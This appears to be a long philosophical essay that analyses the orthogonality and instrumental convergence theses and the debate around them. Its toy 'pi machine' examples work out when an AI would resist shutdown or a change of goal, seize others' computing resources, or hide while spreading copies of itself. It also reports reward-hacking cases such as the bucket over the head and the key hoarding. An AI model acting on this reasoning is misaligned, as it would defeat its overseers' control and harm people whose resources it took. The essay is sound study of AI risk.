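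*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers often move from thinking a superintelligence without humane goals is possible to thinking it is likely, and sometimes almost certain. Developers don't build machines by random draw, but one way to reach near-certainty is to imagine drawing a superintelligence at random. Humane goals make up a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so such a draw would almost surely miss them. The thesis's name may add to the confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility.

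Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence *could easily* have alien goals because simple goals are easier to give it than human ones. A short program can check how many decimals of pi a machine has stored, but nobody knows how to write one that measures human flourishing or justice. A programmer would have to define happiness in terms the programming language contains, and ultimately as mathematical operations and memory addresses. Bostrom calls coding a complete set of human goals this way "hopelessly out of reach".

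Bostrom's footnote about what is easy in practice covers arbitrary goals as well as goals that respect human beings, so a company that set out to build a paperclip maximizer might fail too.

Petersen points out that the goal of making paperclips needs interpreting. It is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or simulated ones. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips would defeat its own purpose. Calculating decimals of pi is a better example for Bostrom, because it leaves much less to interpret.

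His point also works best for a machine whose programmers write its goal by hand. Developers now train their most capable systems instead, so the case that a system "could easily" have unacceptable goals now depends on how training can go wrong. The reward may only approximate what the developers want, or the system may learn a goal that fits its training but leads it astray elsewhere. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives examples of both. One system was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys but also came to treat keys as worth having, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. These cases show that training can produce unintended goals even if those goals are not easy to write down, though the systems were very simple.

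### Can a machine question its own goal?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, and moral reasoning is surely one of them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this exposes an ambiguity in how the argument uses "intelligence". They reconstruct the argument as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but say that the first is about human-like general intelligence and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one has. If the premises do use different senses of "intelligence", the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from them.

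Müller and Cannon then try using "intelligence" in a single sense throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and drop bad ones, as people sometimes do, and the orthogonality thesis looks false. If it means only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that a superintelligence would threaten humanity's survival, though they grant that it could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and poses no threat to humanity's survival, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To pose such a threat, it would have to realize that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think these things could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

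The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a machine could consider the idea that killing everyone would be bad, but might not agree. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he points out that intelligence helps a mind reject false claims as well as accept true ones. Becoming more intelligent does not make anyone more likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If a machine measures value only in games won, then by that measure it is false that killing everyone would be bad, provided the machine won just as many games.

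A machine needs a standard for comparing its goal with others, and the one it has is its current goal. So a paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has. Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine orders the maximizer to adopt the new goal. It promises a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer obeys, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximizer then adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

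This deals with the ambiguity, because a good enough planner could both plot a takeover and examine its own goals. But it assumes that no moral truth would motivate the machine independently of its goal, and Häggström admits that moral realism leaves some of this unsettled. It also assumes that the machine has one fixed goal by which it judges everything else. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. That is true by definition, but we still don't know how many real machines would fit the definition. Human beings mostly don't fit it, which Häggström attributes to our confusion about what we want.

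### Learning a goal

Petersen starts with a machine that has no settled goal. He agrees with Bostrom that nobody can write out a complex goal in advance, so the machine must learn it. But learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones. If that standard is a deeper goal, then the deeper goal was the final one all along, and if there is no standard, the machine is changing its mind arbitrarily. Petersen appeals to coherence to avoid both outcomes. The machine makes a vague goal more specific by fitting it together with its other aims and its beliefs about the world, much as someone who wants to be happy has to work out what that would involve.

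A proposal that Bostrom favors works somewhat like this. The machine considers many candidate utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one:

V(o) = Σₖ P(Uₖ is right | o) × Uₖ(o)

Suppose a machine thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that only usable paperclips count towards its goal and a 10 per cent chance that all paperclips do (the numbers are invented). It can make 200 usable paperclips, which are worth 200 either way, or turn the office and its staff into 1,000 paperclips that nobody will ever use, which have an expected value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. It therefore makes the 200 usable ones. But if the second plan yielded 10,000 paperclips, its expected value would be 1,000, and the machine would choose it. Doubt about the goal restrains this machine only as long as the second plan's value under the less likely interpretation is small enough.

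Petersen therefore needs more than doubt, and he thinks coherence provides it. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so the machine will see no sharp line between itself and later versions that carry on its goal. It is related to its makers in the same way that those later versions are related to it, so it will treat its makers' intentions as relevant to its own goal. It also won't find a sharp line between its makers' goals and everyone else's. It will end up trying to combine all these goals into a coherent whole, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

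Petersen's argument is weakest at the step from understanding the makers' intentions to adopting them. Children still working out what they want from life often understand their parents' hopes very well, and some choose otherwise without being incoherent. Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also concedes that his argument does not apply to a machine with a simple goal specified precisely in advance.

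### What language models understand

Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, can discuss happiness and fairness in ordinary words even though nobody defined either in code. As Thorstad reports, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that these models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal.

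Thorstad tested GPT-4o on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with that aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave moral reasons. He expects more capable systems with broader training to go wrong less often than the simple system that hoarded keys.

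Such models weaken one of Bostrom's supporting claims. If a machine acquires a workable concept of human welfare as it becomes intelligent, its makers can refer to that concept instead of defining it in terms of memory addresses, so specifying humane goals looks less hopeless than it did in 2014. But a machine can understand a value without caring about it. A language model needs much the same grasp of right and wrong to write a convincing villain as to write a saint. Bostrom had already accepted in his 2003 paper that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, and he still held that its designers would choose its original motivations.

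The model's refusal in Thorstad's exchange is behavior, so it is evidence of slightly more than understanding. But it is a single answer to a hypothetical question that drew attention to the moral problem. A better test would give a model both the aim and the means to pursue it, without mentioning ethics, and record what it did over many trials. Researchers can't yet settle the matter by examining a model's internals either. Thorstad cites 2025 work by Sharkey and colleagues on how difficult current systems remain to interpret, and he grants that a system with the goal of disempowering people would have reason to hide it.

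The dispute is also about how bad a goal would have to be to support Bostrom's conclusion. Thorstad notes that a system would count as misaligned, meaning that it has goals people would not want it to have, if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Bostrom's conclusion requires a system that gives far too little weight to human survival and control, or that values something else enough to outweigh them. Thorstad thinks no known case of misalignment comes close to this. But the goal wouldn't have to be as strange as counting grains of sand. A machine that understood human welfare perfectly, and even cared about it a little, could still be dangerous if it cared much more about something else.

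## How power-seeking is derived from a final goal

Power-seeking enters Bostrom's argument through the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is why he expects conflict between people and a machine that cares much more about something else. Such a difference in priorities need not cause conflict by itself. Keen chess players, for example, may care nothing for badminton, but they don't threaten badminton clubs.

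In his 2012 wording of the thesis, Bostrom says that several instrumental values (his term here for instrumental goals) are convergent, meaning that attaining them would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

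The usefulness of power does not by itself make an agent likely to seek it, because an agent pursues a useful thing only if it beats the alternatives. Nearly any adult could use a better memory or a second language, but few spend their evenings acquiring either, because they have better uses for the time. Bostrom notes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons, but it is also more likely to notice when something else outweighs them.

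Bostrom's argument also depends on what "increase the chances" means. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. Raising the probability of success is a natural account if the goal is to prove a theorem, which an agent either does or doesn't do. But the goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as possible can never be completed. For a goal like that, the useful measure is the expected number of decimals, which again means using the expected-utility formula.

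### A hundred days of pi

Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can in 100 days. It produces one batch of digits a day. It can also stop for 10 days to rewrite its own software, after which it runs twice as fast. (These are invented numbers, and they ignore the fact that later decimals take longer to calculate.) If it starts calculating at once, it gets 100 batches. If it improves itself first, it has 90 days left at double speed and gets 180. Suppose it can repeat the improvement as often as it likes, with each round taking 10 days. After *n* rounds:

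Batches of digits = (100 − 10n) × 2ⁿ

| Rounds of improvement | Days left | Batches per day | Total batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| 3 | 70 | 8 | 560 |
| 5 | 50 | 32 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

In the two best plans, the machine spends the first 80 or 90 of the 100 days making itself faster and produces no digits. It doesn't value speed for its own sake, because it never chooses a tenth round, which would make it faster still. But someone who checked on day 75 might well think it did, since it would have done nothing else by then.

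The machine's goal does not guarantee this result, which also depends on how long improvement takes and how much time the machine has. If one round of improvement took 60 days, the machine would have 40 days left at double speed and get only 80 batches, so it would start calculating immediately. It would do the same if it had only 15 days in total.

The example covers two of the five values. Cognitive enhancement is useful because better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions. This assumes that the agent's own thinking limits what it can achieve, and that improving it justifies the resources it takes. Bostrom gives several cases where this fails. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and information that will never change a decision is of no use to it. He also cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches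 itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. A clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that each look good to it but are certain to lose money in combination. But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, has little to lose from its inconsistencies, and removing them takes effort.

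Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it values, with efficiency judged by the agent's own standards. An agent has reason to pursue it only if technology can help with its goal enough to justify the resources and effort required, including the effort of learning to use it. Mechanized looms produced cloth more cheaply, but Bostrom points out that the Luddite hand weavers whose skills they made obsolete may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Even a singleton might leave some technology undeveloped because it had no use for it, or because it feared that rebels could use the technology if its own rule became unstable.

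Bostrom makes his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent, because doing so could give it control over the future. The pi machine has no prospect of such control and improves itself only because its software is easy to improve.

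### Being switched off

Bostrom derives self-preservation from a final goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that still exists later can often help achieve the goal, so it has a reason to keep existing, even if it places no final value on its own survival.

Suppose the pi machine has completed three rounds of improvement. It has 70 days left and expects to produce 560 batches. Its makers announce that they will toss a coin and switch it off if it comes up heads, which halves the expected total to 280. The machine could spend five days making itself impossible to switch off and then calculate for 65 days, for a total of 520. If this is sure to work, the machine will do it, even if the chance of a shutdown is only 8 per cent. But if a failed attempt would certainly get it switched off, then with the coin toss it will try only if its chance of success is above about 54 per cent.

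The argument for self-preservation assumes that the goal is less likely to be achieved if this particular agent stops, which isn't always true. If the makers promised to start an identical copy the moment they switched the machine off, the machine would have nothing to gain by resisting. Bostrom makes this point about software in general, which may have little reason to protect any one copy because it can move between bodies or duplicate itself. Similarly, switching off a machine that has launched a self-steering probe and has no other task would not harm its goal.

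Omohundro had reached similar conclusions by a somewhat different route, and most of them reappear in Bostrom's list. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that goal-seeking systems will have drives to model their own operation and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will then clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. It also describes drives to protect themselves and their utility functions, to acquire resources and use them efficiently, and to avoid "counterfeit utility", which is roughly what a student gets by altering the marks instead of learning the subject.

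The two arguments differ more over how a system becomes a maximizer. In Omohundro's account, a system that starts with vaguer goals becomes more like an expected-utility maximizer as it improves itself. Bostrom's remarks about inconsistent beliefs give some reason to doubt that it would become one completely. Omohundro also makes the stronger claim, since he expects his drives to appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", while Bostrom's formal thesis refers only to many intelligent agents.

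Omohundro's qualification that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for designers to counteract them. But the word "drive", which Bostrom dropped because it suggests an urge, can mislead designers about how to do so. An engineer who thought of self-preservation as an urge might hope to find it and remove it. The pi machine has no such urge. It resists because 520 is more than 280, and it would still resist if an engineer deleted every line of code that mentioned survival.

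To counteract this, designers would have to change the goal or the situation. For example, whenever they switched the machine off, they could credit it with the 560 batches it would have calculated. Resisting would then only reduce its total by 40 batches.

### Keeping the same goal

Now suppose the makers leave the machine running but propose to change its goal from calculating decimals of pi to calculating decimals of *e*. The machine would keep its speed and hardware, but it would calculate no more decimals of pi. By its present goal, the change is therefore as bad as a shutdown, and the machine has the same reason to resist it. This is the derivation of goal-content integrity. The derivation assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal.

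Bostrom considers goal-content integrity, the preservation of an agent's current goals, in a sense more fundamental than survival, since an agent can accept the loss of its hardware if something else will keep pursuing its goal. It applies only to final goals, because any sensible agent will change its instrumental goals when it learns something new.

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make a deal. Other agents may have preferences about its goals and reward or punish it accordingly, as in Häggström's story of the paperclip maximizer and the mountain of paperclips. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also discard part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of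 storage and hardly ever affects a decision. People change their final goals too. Someone who decides to have a child may not care much for children at the time, but may expect to come to love the child for its own sake.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to the derivation. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis is only about means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, so it has not been means-irrational.

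In one of their examples, a woman called Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer has the goal. According to the argument, she therefore never neglects a goal she has.

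Readers debated this with Southan on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, in a thread with the same title. One critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. The paper had already addressed this objection. It argues that depriving yourself of means you will need later is normally irrational, but not when the means is the goal itself, because nobody can fail to achieve a goal they no longer have. The critic replied that failing to achieve a goal doesn't make someone irrational, since people can also fail through bad luck. In the critic's view, people are irrational if they don't take the necessary means while they have the goal, and this is the mistake Marian makes.

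Another participant put the disagreement into symbols. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the state of the world on successive days. V₀ is the goal the agent has when it makes its choice, and V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the goals it will have on those days. An agent could try to maximize either of these sums:

Judging by the present goal: V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

Judging by the goal of the day: V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

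An agent that maximizes the first sum has a reason to protect its goal, whereas one that maximizes the second has a reason to replace its goal with one that is ridiculously easy to satisfy. The same participant thought that nobody had yet found a satisfactory formal description of an AI that was indifferent to changes in its goal. Southan answered that his argument doesn't assume an agent maximizes either sum. In his view, an agent could use its present goal to look ahead and still treat failure at that goal as irrelevant to a future in which it no longer has that goal.

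The critics are right about the expected-utility maximizer in Bostrom's argument. The machine scores abandoning its goal with its present utility function, as it does any other option. In the pi example, abandoning the goal scores 0 against 560. But Southan and his co-authors have found a gap in Bostrom's wording. Bostrom derives goal preservation for intelligent agents in general, and a person can sincerely have a goal and not mind losing it. Some critics in the thread objected that this doesn't count as having a goal. On their view, someone who tells the boss they have a goal of finishing a report, but doesn't care whether it gets finished, is not really telling the truth.

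The objection is also narrower than its title suggests, because Southan denies only that rationality requires AI systems to keep their goals. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he does not predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. The participant who wrote out the two sums thought people would probably build AI systems that keep their goals anyway, because humans are roughly like that, current systems seem a little like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a forecast about the machines people will build, whereas Bostrom's thesis was supposed to apply even to a superintelligence unlike anything we know. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives Bostrom some support from decision theory. It reports a bias towards preserving desires even in agents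 whose desires are picked at random.

### From useful to unlimited

Resource acquisition, the last of the five values, matters most for the takeover argument. People collect far more than they need to live on, and Bostrom attributes much of this to competition for status, friends and influence. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without these social motives would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computers to run its own mind.

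Bostrom's derivation assumes that technology lets the agent convert matter and energy into something that serves its goal, and that acquiring more matter and energy keeps getting easier. Self-replicating spacecraft, known as von Neumann probes, would satisfy the second assumption especially well, because an agent would only have to build and launch one successful probe. The probe's descendants could then gradually colonize a large part of the observable universe without further effort from the agent.

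Because each extra unit of resources takes less effort to acquire than the last, an agent's reason to acquire more becomes a reason to acquire without limit. Suppose the first extra unit is worth 1 to the agent, the second 0.5, the third 0.25, and so on, halving each time. If every unit takes 0.1 worth of effort, the agent stops after the fourth, because the fifth is worth only about 0.06. But if the effort also starts at 0.1 and halves each time, every unit is worth ten times the effort, and the agent never reaches a point where it should stop. The units after the first few add little in total, but the agent keeps acquiring them because it has nothing better to do with the effort.

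This is why Bostrom thinks even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet might spread across space. It could use distant matter to build computers that worked out better ways of arranging the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. It would stop spreading when the accelerating expansion of the universe had put the remaining matter out of reach. Goals with a fixed target, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, need a separate argument, since it is less obvious how extra resources would help achieve them.

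Bostrom's concession about agents that can't easily expand, or that have equally strong competitors, mostly concerns cases where expansion doesn't get easier. A latecomer, for example, may find that others have already taken everything within reach. If a superintelligence doesn't know whether it has powerful rivals, Bostrom says, strategic considerations complicate its reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". In a footnote he adds that it might suspect it was living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Its best course could then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in.

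In the 2012 paper, Bostrom makes his claim about unlimited acquisition specifically for a singleton, which has no rivals. In the conclusion, he warns that a superintelligence calculating pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources "in many situations", but he does not repeat that his argument assumed an absence of rivals.

### People with things a machine could use

So far the pi machine has had no reason to concern itself with anyone except the makers who might interfere with it. But other people own resources too. Suppose that on day 30, with 70 days left and a speed of eight batches a day, the machine learns of a computing centre that would double its speed. It has three options:

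- Ignore the centre and calculate for 70 days: 70 × 8 = 560.
- Work for the owners for 20 days in exchange for the centre: 50 × 16 = 800.
- Spend 10 days seizing the centre: 60 × 16 = 960.

If a failed seizure would leave it with nothing, the machine needs better than an 83 per cent chance of success to prefer seizing the centre to working for it. It would deal reliably with the owners while its chance was below that figure and rob them once it rose above it, without having come to dislike them. What the owners use the centre for doesn't affect the three totals, even if they use it to run a hospital.

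An agent could harm people through indifference. If its utility function counts only decimals of pi, it gives no weight to what people lose when the agent takes their resources. The agent also has a reason to disable people before they can switch it off or build a competitor. It might also use up the resources people need to live, or the matter in their bodies.

A machine with other goals might choose differently. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that something that serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals as a whole. If the pi machine also lost 200 units of utility whenever it robbed someone, seizing the centre would score only 760 and it would work for the owners instead. But this penalty protects the owners only while the stakes are fairly small. If each option offered ten times as much, seizing the centre would score 9,400 even after the penalty,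 against 8,000 for working, and a singleton's options could differ by far more than that.

### The argument restated in 2025

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the argument more forcefully in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare instrumental goals to refuelling a car. Drivers have many different destinations, but almost all of them sometimes need fuel. The comparison illustrates well how different goals can require the same means, but it fits unlimited acquisition less well, because drivers stop filling up when the tank is full.

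The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe has many goals. It may care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", and they assume that keeping today's humans happy, alive and free is not the best way to get any of them. Bostrom gave his machine a single simple goal, such as calculating pi, because he thought such goals were easy to program. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about current training methods, which they think can produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers cannot easily predict or shape.

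Unlimited acquisition is easier to derive for a machine with so many goals than for a machine with a single goal, which might be modest. If even one of ten million preferences is impossible to satisfy fully, the machine always has a use for more resources. But having more preferences also makes it more likely that some of them concern people. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that such a preference may still be bad for people, since a machine might satisfy it better with something other than free human beings. That may be true, but it is a further claim about what training produces, and it does not follow from instrumental convergence.

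Yudkowsky and Soares also say much more than Bostrom about rivals. Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence would do if it thought others might exist, but they treat the possibility as a reason to hurry. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might destroy the first or force it to share the universe. The first therefore has a deadline it doesn't control and might have to act before it is ready. It would also prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, since less can go wrong in a week, and would prefer not to depend on other agents' decisions.

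In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the machine has reason to hide, so it avoids alarming anyone until it has copies of itself in places people don't know about and an industrial base that people can't shut down. These are detailed applications of self-preservation and resource acquisition, and they present them as the kinds of action a superintelligence would be likely to converge on whatever its goals. Bostrom was more cautious. He thought we could predict that a superintelligence would pursue the convergent values, but not the specific actions it would take, because it might well think of plans that had never occurred to us.

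Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the reasoning to several superintelligences, in answer to people who hope that a balance among them would keep any one from dominating. They argue that machines that had already agreed to divide resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers. If so, people are less safe among equally strong competitors than Bostrom's concession suggests, since those competitors might be cautious with each other and still take what they wanted from everyone else. People would be safer if the machines failed to agree and some needed human allies, or if taking from people risked a fight among the machines.

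## What mathematical models of power-seeking prove

The pi machine robbed the computing centre only because the numbers in the example made robbery the better choice. Bostrom's thesis covers "a wide range" of final goals and situations, so proving it requires a way to count goals and a decision about which situations to consider. Several researchers have built mathematical models to do this. Most of them assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, then ask how likely it is to seek power when its goal is unknown.

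A model can prove something true about power without helping Bostrom much. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as resources, would make an agent's final goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
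- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Very few people go as far as trying to control the world.

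In his official thesis, Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. His conclusion about extinction requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but only for the first superintelligence, not for intelligent agents in general.

### An agent with shuffled rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) present what they call the first formal theory of how optimal agents tend to behave. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number.

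A discount rate, γ, determines how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. The agent multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

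They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

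Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. If it could stay in one but only pass through the other, its power would be between 1/2 and 2/3. If it could choose among ten states and stay in any of them, its power would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

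These figures depend on the choice of reward functions. If shutdown were the only state with any reward, it would have the most power in the model. To say something about *most* reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and one part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, with different states in the same pattern. Then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the part with more options as favour the other.

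A simple example is an agent that can move to any of five states, one of which is shutdown, and stay there. The agent is patient enough that only its final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 can be assigned to the states in 120 ways, and shutdown gets the 5 in 24 of them. So shutdown is best in one-fifth of the assignments. In the rest, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can reach the best state only by staying on.

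Patience matters if the good states are further away. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, and the best alternative gives 0.9 but lies beyond a one-step corridor that gives nothing. The agent then compares 0.6 with 0.9γ, so it takes the corridor only if its discount factor γ is above 2/3. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the rewards of shutdown and the corridor. If the rewards were random, it would choose shutdown half the time, however many good states lay beyond the corridor.

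Within the model, this is a version of Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that a reason to avoid shutdown is not a reason to disempower humanity. An agent could keep its options open in order to save the whales, for example. A reason to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't easily stop a machine that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the machine would try.

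### What the count leaves out

Alexander Turner, the lead author, later came to doubt that the result mattered much. In May 2023 he added a note to his post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", meaning the effort to give AI systems acceptable goals. He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The reward function is the agent's goal in the model, but in real training developers use rewards to adjust a system, and the resulting system may not be trying to get reward at all.

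He pointed readers to a follow-up that relies less on optimal agents, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A trained agent need not be even approximately optimal at getting reward, so the paper studies decision-makers that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some setting makes them pursue a different outcome. Imagine a machine with a dial that sends it to any one of the five states. Four of the five settings keep it running, whether it finds its way by perfect planning or by habits it picked up in training. Turner and Tadepalli show that a wide range of decision-makers are retargetable, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

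This answers the complaint that real systems aren't optimal. But we can't infer much about where training will leave the dial by counting its settings. If training reliably leaves it at the setting where the machine accepts shutdown, the other four settings don't matter.

Thorstad makes much the same point about people. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives someone who would rather rob her, so helping is best in one of the two arrangements. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 possible arrangements, and helping is best in only 6 of them. But adding two crimes doesn't make Thorstad more likely to have become a criminal, because the number of available crimes had little effect on how he acquired his values. He thinks the same is true of a machine that learns its values in a reasonably well-chosen environment.

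His other example shows that the count also depends on how one describes the world. It replaces the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a network of linked states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states, the rest of the world still has four, and the rewards are equally random, the best state has a 20 in 24 chance of being in Dreamland. The reasoning that led us to expect the agent to resist shutdown now leads us to expect it to enter Dreamland and stay there.

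If that prediction is right, developers can easily fix the danger by giving every machine a Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is presumably because a sophisticated agent would notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another. The 20 states would then have roughly the same value, and the agent would enter Dreamland in about 1 case in 5, as it did with shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer. But it relies on a judgment about which differences the agent cares about, and the counting argument was attractive because it required no such judgment.

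A defender of Bostrom can make that judgment openly, by arguing that people will mostly build machines to get things done in the outside world. For such a machine, shutdown and counting sheep are equally useless, while the states in which it keeps working vary greatly in usefulness. It therefore has a reason to resist both shutdown and counting sheep. This argument is sensible, but it depends on a forecast about what goals machines will have, and the theorem adds little to it.

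### Desires picked at random

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes much more than avoiding shutdown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the whole list by imagining a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. He assigns a random value to each complete way the world's history might go. Every history has the same expected value, values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it, and the values of different histories are independent. A history includes the agent's own actions, so getting a computing centre by robbery and getting it by honest work are different histories, and the agent may prefer either.

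Gallow counts a choice as convergent if the agent is more likely to make it than it would be by choosing at random from the available options. Most of Bostrom's list fails even this weak test. In a single decision between two options, such as robbery and honest work, there is no bias towards either, because for every set of desires that favours robbery, an equally likely set with all the likes and dislikes reversed favours honest work.

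Biases appear when there are more options or when one choice leads to another. Gallow finds three of them.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An uncertain option's expected utility is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it tends to fall near the middle. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This gives 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5 for an even lottery over four. An option with a wider spread is more likely to be the best available, but also more likely to be the worst. The effect is modest; in one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent's probabilities of choosing each of three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

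The agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes. If it changes its desires now, it will certainly choose the first prize, but if it keeps them, it can choose whichever it likes better. This gives three possible histories, one in which it changes its desires and two in which it keeps them. If the values it assigns to these histories all come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best in 2 cases out of 3.

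The same arithmetic produces a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose the agent can either take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose one of four later prizes. Waiting is best in 4 cases out of 5, the same proportion as for avoiding shutdown in the five-state example.

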